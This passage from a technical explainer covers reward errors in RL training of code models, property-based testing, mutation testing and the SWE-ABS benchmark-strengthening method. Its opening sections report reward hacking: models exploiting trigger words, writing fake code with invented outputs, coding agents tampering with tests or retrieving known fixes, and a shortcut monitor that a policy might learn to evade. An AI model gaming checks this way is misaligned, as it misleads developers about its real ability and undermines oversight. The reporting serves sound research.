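With the "Certainly" fault, the models learned to begin answers with that word and then mostly worked through the problem as before. Soon nearly every answer passed. When all the answers in a group pass, their advantages are zero, so the models stopped improving.

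The "python" fault was much worse because, along with the word, the models began writing something that looked like Python code, followed by a made-up output. This usually gave a wrong answer, but the check rewarded it anyway. The models ended up solving far fewer problems than before training, when they had solved 20.6% and 16.2% at the same sampling temperature as in training.

The three faults that accept wrong answers under a fixed rule never reject a correct answer, so J was never negative, and the random-error formula would predict slow improvement at worst. The formula fails here because it assumes that a wrong answer's chance of passing doesn't depend on what the answer looks like. When that chance depends on something the policy controls, the policy can raise the false-pass rate by changing what it writes.

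Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how often the trigger appeared before training and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average. They tested 51 three-word phrases as triggers on OLMo. "Reason step by" was fairly common and tended to appear in worse answers. When the check accepted any answer containing it, the model ended up repeating its instructions and solved about 2% of the problems. "Let me verify" also tended to appear in worse answers but was rarer, and the model learned to solve problems without using it.

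The error rate before training can therefore be misleading. The check that accepts any answer close to the right one allows both overestimates and underestimates. When the researchers made it accept near misses on only one side, it had fewer false passes at the start but did more damage, probably because it pushed the models to miss in that direction.

False failures were much less harmful, because a model can often avoid them and still give correct answers. In an extreme case, the check rejected every answer in English, so Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic then improved.

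The researchers also replaced the faulty check with a correct one on some of the steps. A correct check on one step in ten was enough to get the models past most of the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse took one on every second step. Even then, the trigger usually remained, and the models learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

These faults are artificial, and real test suites rarely accept a program because it contains a particular word. But the pattern held across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters.

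### Shortcuts by coding agents

A coding agent has more ways to get a false pass than a model that writes single functions. It can run commands, read files and sometimes use the internet, while the harness checks only the final code. The agent might look up the published fix or interfere with the tests. *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team dealt with such shortcuts when training its Qwen-Turbo model.

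The team had already blocked some shortcuts by removing later changes from each project's history and cutting off internet access where a task didn't need it. In the training data, attempts that tampered with the tests or the harness then passed less often than average. Only 4.32% of attempts retrieved an existing solution, but those still passed more often than average, at 72.34% compared with 59.99% overall.

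The team then added a monitor that examined the full record of each attempt, including its commands, edits and network use. If an attempt matched a known shortcut, the monitor reduced its reward. An AI reviewer regularly searched recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list.

These are the averages across SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro:

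| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained without the monitor scores almost eight points higher on total pass rate but 20 points lower on passes without a flagged shortcut. During its training, the total pass rate could stay high even as passes without shortcuts fell sharply.

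The real difference in ability is probably smaller than 20 points. An agent that takes a shortcut might have solved the task without it, but the first row counts that attempt as a failure. The monitor also determines which passes count as free of shortcuts, and the second model was trained against the same monitor. If that model learned a shortcut the monitor doesn't detect, the table includes the result as a pass without shortcuts. A separate review of the final attempts, by people or a different monitor, would have made the result more convincing.

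The Qwen Team filtered the tasks before training because a monitor for shortcuts doesn't help when the tests require something the instructions never mention. An AI agent inspected each project, its instructions and its tests, then judged whether the instructions were clear enough to act on and whether the tests checked what the instructions asked for. Compared with human labels, the agent did worse on the second judgement. Even with example judgements and the reference patch, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 81 for matching tests and 91 for clear instructions.

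The filter flagged far more of the tasks a model never solved than of those it usually solved. Without such a filter, a developer could mistake unfair tests for difficult problems and use a lot of computing power on them. Training on the filtered tasks gave better results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and similar ones on SWE-bench Verified.

### Is an imperfect check good enough?

The title of Plesner and colleagues' paper says that an imperfect verifier is good enough, but the paper limits this claim to the settings they tested. The Qwen Team argues that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow", so developers have to keep improving the verifier along with the policy.

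Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic checks and concluded that most of the apparent disagreement comes from studying different kinds of error:

- Random errors mostly slow training down. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on a maths benchmark after training with flipped rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% without any flips.
- Persistent errors that the policy can't trigger have a limited or gradual cost. The MBPP experiment found hardly any. In maths, wrong reference answers taken from a model's own mistakes cost between 1.5 and 9.8 points, depending on how many there were.
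- False passes that the policy can trigger lead to plateaus or collapse, sometimes from a low initial error rate.

So "good enough" fairly describes the first group and often the second. There are exceptions even for random errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. A judge of 4 billion parameters wasn't good enough. Qwen3 8B's score peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Qwen3 8B seems to have exploited the judge's errors, though each judge had only one run and the researchers didn't identify what it was exploiting.

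Whether a policy finds an exploitable error in a check depends on the policy as well as the check. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models could overwrite their own test harness, and only two of eight learned to cheat when trained by reinforcement learning alone. In another study, cheating succeeded most readily when honest attempts rarely earned a reward. This fits how advantages are calculated, since a false pass gets the largest advantage when nothing else in the group passes.

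A more capable policy can presumably find more of the errors in a check, which supports the Qwen Team's position, but the team's claim about every fixed reward function is too broad. Four tests cover every possible input to a deterministic function of two true-or-false values, so an incorrect function can't pass them all unless the policy can affect the harness. Few useful programs are that simple, and coding agents work on large projects with incomplete tests. In those projects, it seems safer to assume that some exploitable errors exist and that a better policy will find more of them.

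Most of the evidence comes from other settings. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most used maths problems. Only seven tested a defence against exploitable false passes during training. Gupta and Joshi say that nobody has studied errors in agents' checks during training. This overlooks the Qwen Team's experiment, but one company's results on one model aren't enough to settle the question.

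They recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own programs at the start and end of training, and tracking a more trustworthy score alongside the reward. In the MBPP experiment, the added tests provided that score and showed that the extra reward reflected no measurable gain in ability. Such a score needs tests that reject wrong programs the original suite accepts, and these tests are slow to write by hand.

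## Property-based testing: checking general statements on many inputs

Property-based testing can produce hundreds of tests from one general statement. A programmer writes a property, a statement that should hold for every allowed input and that a machine can check on any single run. A tool then generates inputs and looks for one that breaks the property. Nobody has to work out the right output for each input. Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a tool for Haskell programs. The most popular such tool for Python is Hypothesis.

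### Generating inputs and shrinking failures

This Hypothesis test checks that reordering a list doesn't change its median:

```
numbers = st.lists(st.integers(-1000, 1000), min_size=1)

@given(st.data())
def test_reordering(data):
    xs = data.draw(numbers)
    ys = data.draw(st.permutations(xs))
    assert median(xs) == median(ys)
```

The first line defines a generator, which describes how to produce random inputs. This one produces lists of whole numbers from −1,000 to 1,000, with at least one element because our specification doesn't allow empty lists. The test draws a list `xs`, reorders its numbers to make `ys`, and compares the results for the two lists.

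Writing a generator means deciding which inputs the program has to handle. Increment's *In praise of property-based testing* argues that this exposes assumptions programmers made without noticing, and that these are often wrong.

Keles (2026), in *Ephyra*, shows the loop that QuickCheck runs:

1. Generate an input. The size limit starts small and grows slowly during the run.
2. Check the property on it. If the input isn't an allowed one, discard it without counting a pass.
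3. If the property holds, count a pass and go back to step 1, until the budget runs out.
4. If the property fails, shrink the input and report it.

Shrinking means looking for a simpler input that still fails, because a programmer can see what is wrong much more easily from a list of two elements than from a list of forty. Suppose the median function that never sorts first returns −5 for [12, −5, 40] but 12 when the test reorders the list to [−5, 12, 40]. The tool removes 40, and the test still fails, so it keeps the shorter list. Removing another element would make the test pass, because a list of one element has only one order. The tool then tries smaller numbers and ends with [0, 1], for which the function returns 1, and [1, 0], for which it returns 0.

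Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default. If they all pass, the 3% bound from random testing applies, but only to failures of the tested property on inputs like those the generator produces.

### What a pass means depends on the property

A correct median function has all four properties in this table. The columns are for three wrong functions: one that never sorts, one that sorts but returns the upper of the two middle values when the list has even length, and one that returns the mean. Each cell gives the smallest list that exposes the error.

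| Property | Never sorts | Upper middle value | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result lies between the smallest and largest elements | never fails | never fails | never fails |
| Reordering the list doesn't change the result | [0, 1] | never fails | never fails |
| At least half the elements are no larger than the result, and at least half are no smaller | [0, 1, 0] | never fails | [0, 0, 1] |
| Changing the sign of every element changes the sign of the result | never fails | [0, 1] | never fails |

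The first property accepts all three functions. The third comes closest to a definition of the median, but for [1, 2, 3, 4] it allows any result from 2 to 3, so it can't detect a wrong rule for even lengths.

Several weak properties can together imply a strong one that none of them states. Suppose we also require that adding a number to every element adds the same number to the result. Let m be the result for [a, b]. Changing the signs gives [−a, −b], with result −m. Adding a + b to both elements gives [b, a], with result a + b − m. But [b, a] is a reordering of [a, b], so its result must also be m. Therefore m = a + b − m, so the three properties together force m to be the midpoint, (a + b)/2.

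This works only for lists of two. A function that sorts its list and, for even lengths, returns whichever middle value is nearer the mean, or their midpoint if they are equally near, satisfies all five properties. But on [0, 1, 2, 10] it returns 2 instead of the median, 1.5. To catch this error, someone has to state the rule for even lengths directly.

Tests of sorting functions can also miss bugs. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* that checking whether the output is in order doesn't catch a function that drops elements. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) gave an AI agent a list of useful properties, including that a list has the same set of elements before and after sorting. But sets ignore repeats. In *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe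 a faulty quicksort that passes both checks even though it drops repeated elements, turning [0, 0] into [0]. A test that compares how often each element occurs would catch this bug.

### Common kinds of property

Most properties belong to a few families, and each of these has exposed real bugs:

- Round trip: undoing an operation gives back the original. Maaz and colleagues' agent tested a function from a toolkit for Amazon's cloud that splits a dictionary into chunks. Joining the chunks should restore the dictionary, but the function returned the first chunk again and again.
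- Invariant: every output has some feature. One of NumPy's random-number functions should never return a negative number, but rounding errors sometimes made it do so.
- Simple model: the output matches that of a simpler program. An agent in Naziri and colleagues' study wrote a 92-line Python model of the manual for cronie, which runs jobs on a schedule. The test found that cronie's listing tool included a Monday for a job that should run only on Sundays, Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays.
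- Relation between runs: the outputs for related inputs fit together. In cronie, for example, the schedule `@weekly` should give the same times as `0 0 * * 0`.

Researchers call the last kind a metamorphic relation, and testing with it metamorphic testing. A tester runs the program on one input, changes the input in a known way, runs the program again and compares the outputs. The reordering and sign-change properties are both metamorphic relations. According to the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), the main advantage is that testers can generate huge numbers of tests without knowing any of the correct outputs.

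This helps with the program that plans the shortest route for 500 deliveries. Doubling every distance should double the length of the route, and listing the deliveries in another order should not change it. A planner that breaks either relation has a bug. But if no distances tie, a planner that always picks the nearest remaining delivery as the next stop satisfies both relations, and its routes can be much longer than the shortest one.

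Naziri and colleagues sampled 500 tests that an agent had written for ten large programs. They estimated that 54% of all the agent's tests checked a condition on a single run, 21% checked a metamorphic relation, 19% checked agreement with another implementation, and only 3.5% checked a round trip. An AI model sorted the tests into these categories, and a second model agreed on 82% of the tests it reviewed.

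### How many bugs properties find

Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, ran the test suites of 40 projects that use Hypothesis on mutants, which are copies of a program with a small deliberate fault. On average, each property-based test found about 50 times as many mutants as a unit test. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that this holds after controlling for how much code the tests run. The figure doesn't show that an hour spent on properties finds 50 times as many faults, because it compares single tests, and a property-based test runs the program many times and is usually harder to write.

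Of the mutants that property-based tests found, 76% turned up within the first 20 inputs, so more inputs of the same kind bring diminishing returns. The figure excludes mutants that no input exposed, so it doesn't show how many of those a better generator would have found.

Maaz and colleagues tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation, proposed properties, wrote and ran the tests, and decided which failures were real bugs. It produced 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed 50 of them and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be worth reporting to the maintainers. They estimated the cost at about $10 per valid bug.

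The 50 reports came from the 80% that the model had scored highest, so the share of valid reports among all 984 is probably lower. The two reviewers often disagreed before they discussed their verdicts. The model's scoring did help identify valid reports, since 18 of the 21 with full marks were valid.

Some of the dubious failures came from properties that looked reasonable. For example, the agent tested whether a date library always places Easter on a Sunday and found years in which it doesn't. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because one of the function's options uses a different calendar.

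Naziri and colleagues tried a similar agent with Claude Opus 5 on databases, compilers and other programs outside the Python libraries of the first study. They sampled 30 of its failing checks, and nine (30%) revealed real faults. The earlier 56% isn't directly comparable because it covers only failures that the agent had chosen to report.

The researchers filtered failures with a model, read the candidates themselves, and reported 180 bugs. By the time of the paper, maintainers had confirmed 109 and rejected three. Of the confirmed bugs, 65 were new, and other people had independently reported the other 44. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, hangs or uncaught exceptions. The rest were wrong results, which a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would miss. However, one fuzzer found 23 compiler crashes that the agent missed, while the agent found four others.

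### Properties as feedback and as a reward

A violated property can also help a model repair its own code. In *PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025), one agent wrote a program and another derived properties from the problem description. The second agent dropped any property that contradicted the example tests, then tested the program on 64 inputs. If the program failed, the first agent received the violated property and the failing input with the fewest tokens, and tried again up to five times.

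Claude Sonnet 4 solved 63.1% of LiveCodeBench problems without this loop and 75.5% with it. The best competing method reached 72.8% with the same number of attempts. On the easy problems, short counterexamples helped more than long ones, as they do for people. The shortest failing input raised the average pass rate by 13.2 points and the longest by 9.1.

The experiment also gives a rough false-pass rate for model-written properties. In one analysis, 25.3% of the programs initially gave wrong answers. Adding the properties exposed about half of these programs, and the rest broke none on the inputs tried.

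Using properties as a training reward is riskier. A median function that always returns 0 passes the reordering and sign-change properties on every list, so a reward based on those two would give it the maximum score.

*NormWorlds-CF* (2026) avoids this kind of shortcut in a different field, reasoning about rules, by using two kinds of metamorphic relations in its reward. Some require the model's answer to stay the same, for example when irrelevant material is added, and others require it to change. A model that always gave the same answer would satisfy only the first kind.

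*SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write specifications for existing Dafny programs. A verifier also accepts weak specifications, such as the earlier one that required only that the median be in the list. SpecRL therefore also rewards specifications for rejecting results that the program can't produce. With models of four sizes, this reward led to stronger specifications than a simpler one based on reference answers. But SpecRL treats the program's behaviour as correct. For the median function that never sorts, the strongest specification would therefore require the result to be the element at position n // 2 of the unsorted list.

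Neither project uses properties to reward a policy for writing ordinary programs, so they are only indirect evidence about how well that would work.

### Vacuous properties

A property is vacuous if no plausible fault would make it fail. Models often wrote vacuous properties when researchers first asked them for properties. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) used documentation for 40 Python functions, and Maaz and colleagues report that its best setup captured at most 21% of the documented properties. According to the survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), many of the properties in that study were trivial, such as checking that a function returns a value of the right type, and others were false.

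Trivial checks can still be useful. Ravi and Coblenz found that tests for exceptions, types and membership of a collection were over 19 times as effective at finding mutants as other property-based tests, probably because many small faults make a program crash or return something obviously wrong. The median function that never sorts does neither, since it always returns a number from the list.

The 2023 study also suggests detecting vacuous properties by corrupting the function's output and seeing whether the test fails. For a sorting function, we could swap two unequal elements of the result. If the test still passes, it isn't checking the order.

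A model can also turn a good property into a bad test. *Agentic Proof and Property-Based Testing via Property-Templates in Data-Intensive Computing* (2026) counts a test as faithful only if it runs and matches the property's English description. For Spark, a system for processing large datasets, 92.8% of the tests a model wrote without a template were faithful. The share fell to 82.5% when the model had to assemble tests from ready-made generators, mostly because more tests failed to run.

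### Inputs the generator misses

Even a strong property won't expose a bug if the generator never produces an input that violates it. The quicksort that drops repeats fails only on lists with repeats. Suppose a generator makes each list by drawing five integers independently from −1,000 to 1,000, all equally likely. Only about 0.5% of its lists contain a repeat, so a test on 100 lists has a 61% chance of missing the bug. If the generator draws from 0 to 9, about 70% of the lists contain a repeat, and the test will almost certainly fail within a few tries.

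One of the agent's tests for the PostgreSQL database used this idea. It drew the rows' sort values from only five numbers and a missing value, so that rows often tied. The input that exposed a bug contained a tie.

PBT-Bench measures how well models find such inputs. Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, chosen so that generic random inputs would rarely trigger them. The nine models tested had to work out the properties from the documentation and write suitable generators. They found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs.

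Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2% of the bugs when told to write property-based tests, but only 39.3% when asked for a test that fails. With the simpler request, it usually stopped after exposing one bug. The researchers attributed most of the gain to the instructions to use Hypothesis and cover the whole specification.

In 31% of a sample of failures, the model had used Hypothesis's `assume` function, which discards unwanted inputs, to discard exactly those that would have triggered the bug. For the quicksort, `assume(len(set(xs)) == len(xs))` would do this, because it excludes every list with repeats. In another 31%, the range of values was wrong.

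Tests discard some inputs because a program may fail on inputs it was never meant to accept. Maaz and colleagues told their agent to risk missing some valid inputs rather than test invalid ones, which reduces false failures but increases false passes. Naziri and colleagues describe an agent that found and reported a failure in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, but left the failing case out of its final test, so anyone who kept only the test would have missed the bug.

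Agents can also improve generators. Keles had agents optimise generators against measures such as the variety of inputs, and found 349 bugs in 14 systems this way. But the agents sometimes raised the score without making the tests better at finding faults. The platform *Etna* (2026) instead measures whether generators expose planted faults that are known to break the specification.

### Properties copied from the code

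A model that reads the median function could propose testing that the result is the element at position n // 2. The function has this property on every list, so the test would never find the error, and it would fail if someone later corrected the function.

This is acceptable for regression testing, which checks for unintended changes to a program that people already trust, but newly generated code has no trusted version to preserve. *Generating Property-Based Regression Tests from Source Code Semantics* (2026) derives properties from Java code for regression testing. Its tests caught more mutants than those of EvoSuite, an established test generator, on one set of programs and slightly fewer on another.

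Shukla and colleagues compared the two sources of properties on 25 applications that coding agents had built from written requirements. One agent saw only the code, while the other first wrote properties from the requirements and then read the code to look for inputs that might break them. Both agents used Claude Opus 5.

| | Started from requirements | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 566 | 1,384 |
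| Candidate bugs found | 126 | 113 |
| Found by this method alone | 56 | 43 |

Only 70 of the 169 bugs were found by both methods. Errors in calculations or in how an application's state changes made up 61% of the bugs that only the first method found, and 31% of those that only the second found. The code-only method was better at exposing badly handled inputs. The totals are less certain than if maintainers had confirmed the bugs, because an AI reviewer decided which failures were bugs. The reviewer did not know which method had produced each failure.

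In a separate comparison, an agent that took its properties only from the requirements found fewer bugs than one that took them only from the code. Requirements rarely mention every unusual input, and reading the code can reveal which ones to test.

Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Test Generation* that if a model writes a function's documentation from buggy code, properties based on that documentation still come from the code. A tester could therefore copy the bug into the properties without ever opening the source file.

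Separating the tester from the programmer helps even when the code is correct. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) planted 46 faults in three small services. A model that started without the programming agent's conversation wrote tests that caught more of the faults than the agent's own tests did. Using a model from another company did not improve the results further. The independent tests occasionally rejected correct behaviour because the tester had misread the specification.

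## Mutation testing and tests built to reject wrong programs

Several of the studies above planted faults in working programs to see which tests would detect them. This is called mutation testing, and programmers use it to judge a test suite. A tool makes many mutants of a program they trust, each with one small change, and runs the suite on every one. The suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it; otherwise the mutant survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

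### Four mutants of the median function

This median function is correct:

```
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    n = len(s)
    if n % 2 == 1:
        return s[n // 2]
    return (s[n // 2 - 1] + s[n // 2]) / 2
```

The table shows the results for four mutants of it. The three original tests, which the function that never sorts passed, expect 7 for [7], 2 for [1, 2, 3], and 6 for [1, 4, 6, 8, 9]. Two new tests expect 2 for [3, 1, 2] and 1.5 for [1, 2].

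| Change to the program | Original tests | With the new tests |
|---|---|---|
| The odd-length branch returns `s[n // 2 - 1]` | Killed: [1, 2, 3] gives 1 | Killed |
| `n % 2 == 1` becomes `n % 2 != 1` | Killed: [1, 2, 3] gives 1.5 | Killed |
| `sorted(xs)` becomes `list(xs)` | Survives | Killed: [3, 1, 2] gives 1 |
| The last line subtracts instead of adding | Survives | Killed: [1, 2] gives −0.5 |

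The original tests have a mutation score of 50%, and the new tests raise it to 100%. Two mutants survived the original tests because those tests included no unsorted list and no list of even length.

Some unsorted lists would not kill the mutant that omits the sort. On [3, 2, 1] it correctly returns 2, because the middle element is the same before and after sorting. To kill a mutant, a test has to run the changed code, the change has to make a difference on that input, and the difference has to reach a result that the test checks.

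### Why small faults might be enough

Real mistakes can be much larger than a changed sign. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, argued that tests that uncover simple errors will in many cases also uncover much more complex ones. They called this the coupling effect.

The method also assumes that the program is nearly right. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, assume that the program's author was "a competent programmer who had a good understanding of the task". If such a program is wrong, it should be close to a correct one, so its faults should resemble those of a mutant.

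Neither assumption always holds. Suppose someone replaces `sorted(xs)` with `sorted(xs, key=str)`, which compares numbers as text, as JavaScript's default sort does. The function then sorts [10, 9, 1] incorrectly, but it passes all five tests because they contain only single digits. The suite's perfect score was based on four mutants, none of which had this fault.

### Equivalent mutants

Some mutants can't be killed. Suppose the odd-length branch returns `s[(n - 1) // 2]` instead of `s[n // 2]`. For any odd n = 2k + 1, both expressions give k, so the mutant returns the same result as the original on every list. Programmers call this an equivalent mutant. If we add it to the other four, the mutation score drops to 80%, and no further test can raise it.

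The same change to the second `n // 2` in the last line introduces a real fault. For [1, 2], the program would add 1 to itself and return 1 instead of 1.5.

Mutation scores should therefore leave out equivalent mutants, but no procedure can identify all of them. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5% to 20% of mutants are equivalent. If nobody removes them, a suite that kills every other mutant will score between 80% and 95%. Someone has to examine the surviving mutants to tell whether the tests have gaps.

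Mutation testing also takes a lot of computing time. Running a one-minute test suite on 1,000 mutants takes almost 17 hours, although a tool can save time by stopping each mutant's run at the first failed test. Kiele and colleagues say that computing a mutation score for Google's two billion lines of code is generally infeasible.

### Why running a line isn't the same as checking it

Code coverage is quicker to measure because a tool only has to run the suite once and record which parts of the program it reaches. Statement coverage is the share of statements that run. Branch coverage is the share of branches taken, counting the true and false outcomes of an `if` as separate branches.

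The body of the correct median function has five statements. The three original tests run four of them, so statement coverage is 80%, and they take one of the two branches, so branch coverage is 50%. Adding only the test with [1, 2] raises both to 100%. Every test runs the line that sorts, but the mutant without that line still passes them all.

A test counts towards coverage even if it doesn't check a result. Calling `median([7])` and `median([1, 2])` and ignoring the answers also gives full coverage, but would kill only mutants that crash or never finish. *Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that coverage measures how much code runs, not whether the tests verify what it does.

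Low coverage is still a useful warning, because a test can't notice a fault in code that it never runs.

### Whether the scores predict real bug detection

Two earlier studies, mostly of human-written tests, cast doubt on both measures. Larger suites tend to have higher coverage, kill more mutants and catch more bugs. When the researchers compared suites of the same size, the correlations largely disappeared. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated the analysis for tests written by AI models, in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*

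The study had 11 models write tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. Two of the models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 13 settings. Each setting produced one suite for the fixed version of each method and another for the buggy version, for a total of 8,268 suites. A suite caught a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed method and failed on the buggy one.

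These are the correlations across the 13 settings when the models saw the fixed code:

| Measure | Correlation with the share of bugs caught |
|---|---|
| Branch coverage | 0.86 |
| Mutation score, counting all mutants | 0.86 |
| Statement coverage | 0.62 |
| Mutation score, counting only mutants in code that the tests ran | 0.49 |

Models whose tests scored higher on branch coverage or mutation score tended to catch more real bugs. Both correlations remained fairly strong when the researchers cut the test suites to equal size. But with only 13 data points, a correlation of 0.86 is compatible with a true value from about 0.6 to 0.96. The results give no reason to prefer mutation score to branch coverage for ranking models. When the mutation score counts only mutants that the tests reached, the correlation is much weaker and not statistically significant, so much of the full score's usefulness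 may come from how much code the tests run.

Within a single model, the correlations were weak. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the measures are better for comparing models than for comparing suites from the same model. Their evidence about suites from the same model is limited. They compared random selections of 100 methods, and each model had written only one suite per method, so the selections differed mainly in which methods they contained. This comparison can't show whether the better-scoring of two suites for the same method would catch more bugs.

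The measures stopped being useful when the models were given the buggy code. Coverage then correlated only weakly with the share of bugs caught. One of the bugs made a text comparison return false for two objects that both contained "abc", because they had different types. A model wrote a test expecting true when given the fixed method, but a test expecting false when given the buggy one. Both tests run the faulty comparison, but the second passes on the buggy code and would fail if the bug were fixed.

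Mutation testing doesn't apply here, because it starts from a suite that passes on the unchanged program. A tester would have to discard any test that exposes the bug before making the first mutant.

This limits what either score can show about newly generated code, because nobody yet knows whether that code is correct. Both scores are more informative when a trusted solution exists, as one does for benchmarks and many training problems.

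### Mutants written to survive

Traditional tools make mutants by fixed rules, such as replacing a plus with a minus. Kiele and colleagues instead gave five AI models problems from HumanEval and MBPP, each with a correct solution and the original tests, and asked for subtly wrong programs that would still pass. They counted an attempt as successful if the mutant passed the original tests but failed the extended ones.

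| Method | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Model that sees the tests | 87.7% | 79.1% |
| Model that doesn't see the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| mutmut, a rule-based tool | 4.4% | 5.7% |

Some of the programs counted as successes on MBPP may not be wrong, since its extended tests sometimes use inputs that the problem doesn't allow. Even so, the gap is very large. A test suite can be good at catching accidental mistakes and still accept most wrong programs that a model has designed to pass it. The ability to reject such programs matters more when the tests are a training reward, because the policy may learn to exploit the tests' weaknesses.

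Chang and colleagues turned mutation testing into a contest between two agents. Over several rounds, one writes tests and the other writes one-line mutants that survive them. On real bugs in Java projects, the resulting tests had a detection rate 8.56% higher than the best earlier language-model method and 50.20% higher than EvoSuite. Both agents treat the starting program as correct.

### How SWE-ABS strengthens a benchmark

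SWE-ABS applies these ideas to SWE-bench Verified, where each task comes with a reference patch. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 for every step that needed a model. They first gave it the issue, the reference patch and the original tests, and had it write additional tests.

The first stage increases coverage. A program analysis finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed code or depend on it. If the existing tests miss any of these lines, the model writes more tests to run them.

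In the second stage, the model writes up to two mutants per task, which are patches that should pass the original tests but behave wrongly. Three AI judges then vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference patch. If a wrong mutant passes the strengthened suite, the model writes a test that the mutant fails and the reference patch passes.

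One task involves a reader for QDP, a scientific data format. The reader accepted commands only in capitals, although the format allows any mix of upper and lower case. The format also uses "NO" for a missing value. The reference patch converts each entry to capitals before comparing it with "NO", while a mutant accepts only "NO" and "no". The mutant passes the existing tests because they contain only those two spellings, but it fails on a file that contains "No".

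The final tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches, or about one in five, from the top 30 agents on the public leaderboard at the end of 2025. All 30 agents changed rank. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, putting it in fifth place, and the second-place agent took the lead with 65.4%.

Yu and colleagues count a task as strengthened if the new tests reject at least one patch that had passed before. By this measure, SWE-ABS strengthened 251 of the 500 tasks, compared with 10 for UTBoost, at a cost of about $2.50 per task. The gains came in three steps:

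| Tests added | Tasks strengthened | Average fall in agents' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Initial tests from GPT-5 | 190 | 10.34 points |
| Plus the coverage stage | 198 | 11.30 points |
| Plus the mutant stage | 251 | 14.56 points |

The coverage stage added eight tasks, while the mutants added 53. This fits the median example, where a suite with full coverage failed to detect that the sort was missing. Simply asking a model for tests accounts for about 70% of the fall in scores, although Yu and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that adversarial test generation beats it. The mutant stage also took extra computing, and the experiment doesn't show what further ordinary tests would have achieved with the same computing.

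Yu and colleagues also applied SWE-ABS to 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and strengthened the tests for 97 of them (64.7%). Agents solve far fewer tasks on that benchmark, so a harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have stricter tests. The sample included only tasks that some agent had solved, which raises the percentage a little because an unsolved task has no passing patch to reject.

Few of the newly rejected patches had the kind of small slip that rule-based mutants imitate. In a sample of 100, Yu and colleagues classified 47 as logic errors, 35 as incomplete fixes and only one as an off-by-one error. This suggests that mutants for this purpose should resemble plausible misunderstandings of the issue. It doesn't show that agents rarely make small slips, because the original tests had probably already caught most of the obvious ones.

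For example, one Django issue concerns a button that saves a copy of a record as a new one. The button should appear for anyone with permission to add records, but an agent's patch also required permission to change them. The original tests didn't include a user who could add records but not change them, so the patch passed.

### Whether the stronger tests are fair

Tests written with the reference patch in view can easily require details of that patch, so SWE-ABS has several safeguards. After writing the initial tests, the model looks for requirements that tie them to the reference, such as exact error messages or an unnecessary order, and loosens them. In one case, it replaced a test for a complete error message with checks for a few important words, such as the name of the missing column. The reference patch must also pass the final suite.

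As another safeguard, the model relaxes any test that rejects a mutant the AI judges consider equivalent to the reference patch. The judges agreed with human labels on 98 of 100 mutants.

Equivalent mutants are a weak test of fairness, though. They start from the reference patch, so they are likely to keep its names, messages and output format. One example in the paper is the reference patch with a comment removed, so it could not reveal an over-strict test. A correct patch by someone who hasn't seen the reference can differ in many more ways.

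Yu and colleagues therefore inspected the tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found the 53 tasks with over-strict tests. In one of these, pytest crashed when it tried to display certain values. The reference patch fixes the crash and also limits the displayed text to 42 characters. The new tests require that limit, even though it isn't in the issue.

They report a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but this is the share of tasks with an over-strict test (53 of 500), so it doesn't show how many correct patches the tests rejected. It also describes the tests before they were corrected. If we leave out those 53 tasks, agents' scores fall by an average of 11.2 points instead of 14.6.

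Some of the remaining rejections are also debatable. One Django task asks for a change in how the software passes a database password to another program. The reference patch converts the password to text first, but 25 agents' patches don't, and all 25 fail a new test that uses a number as the password. They are wrong if Django's specification allows passwords that aren't text, but Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't make clear whether it does.

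### Rewarding a model for useful tests

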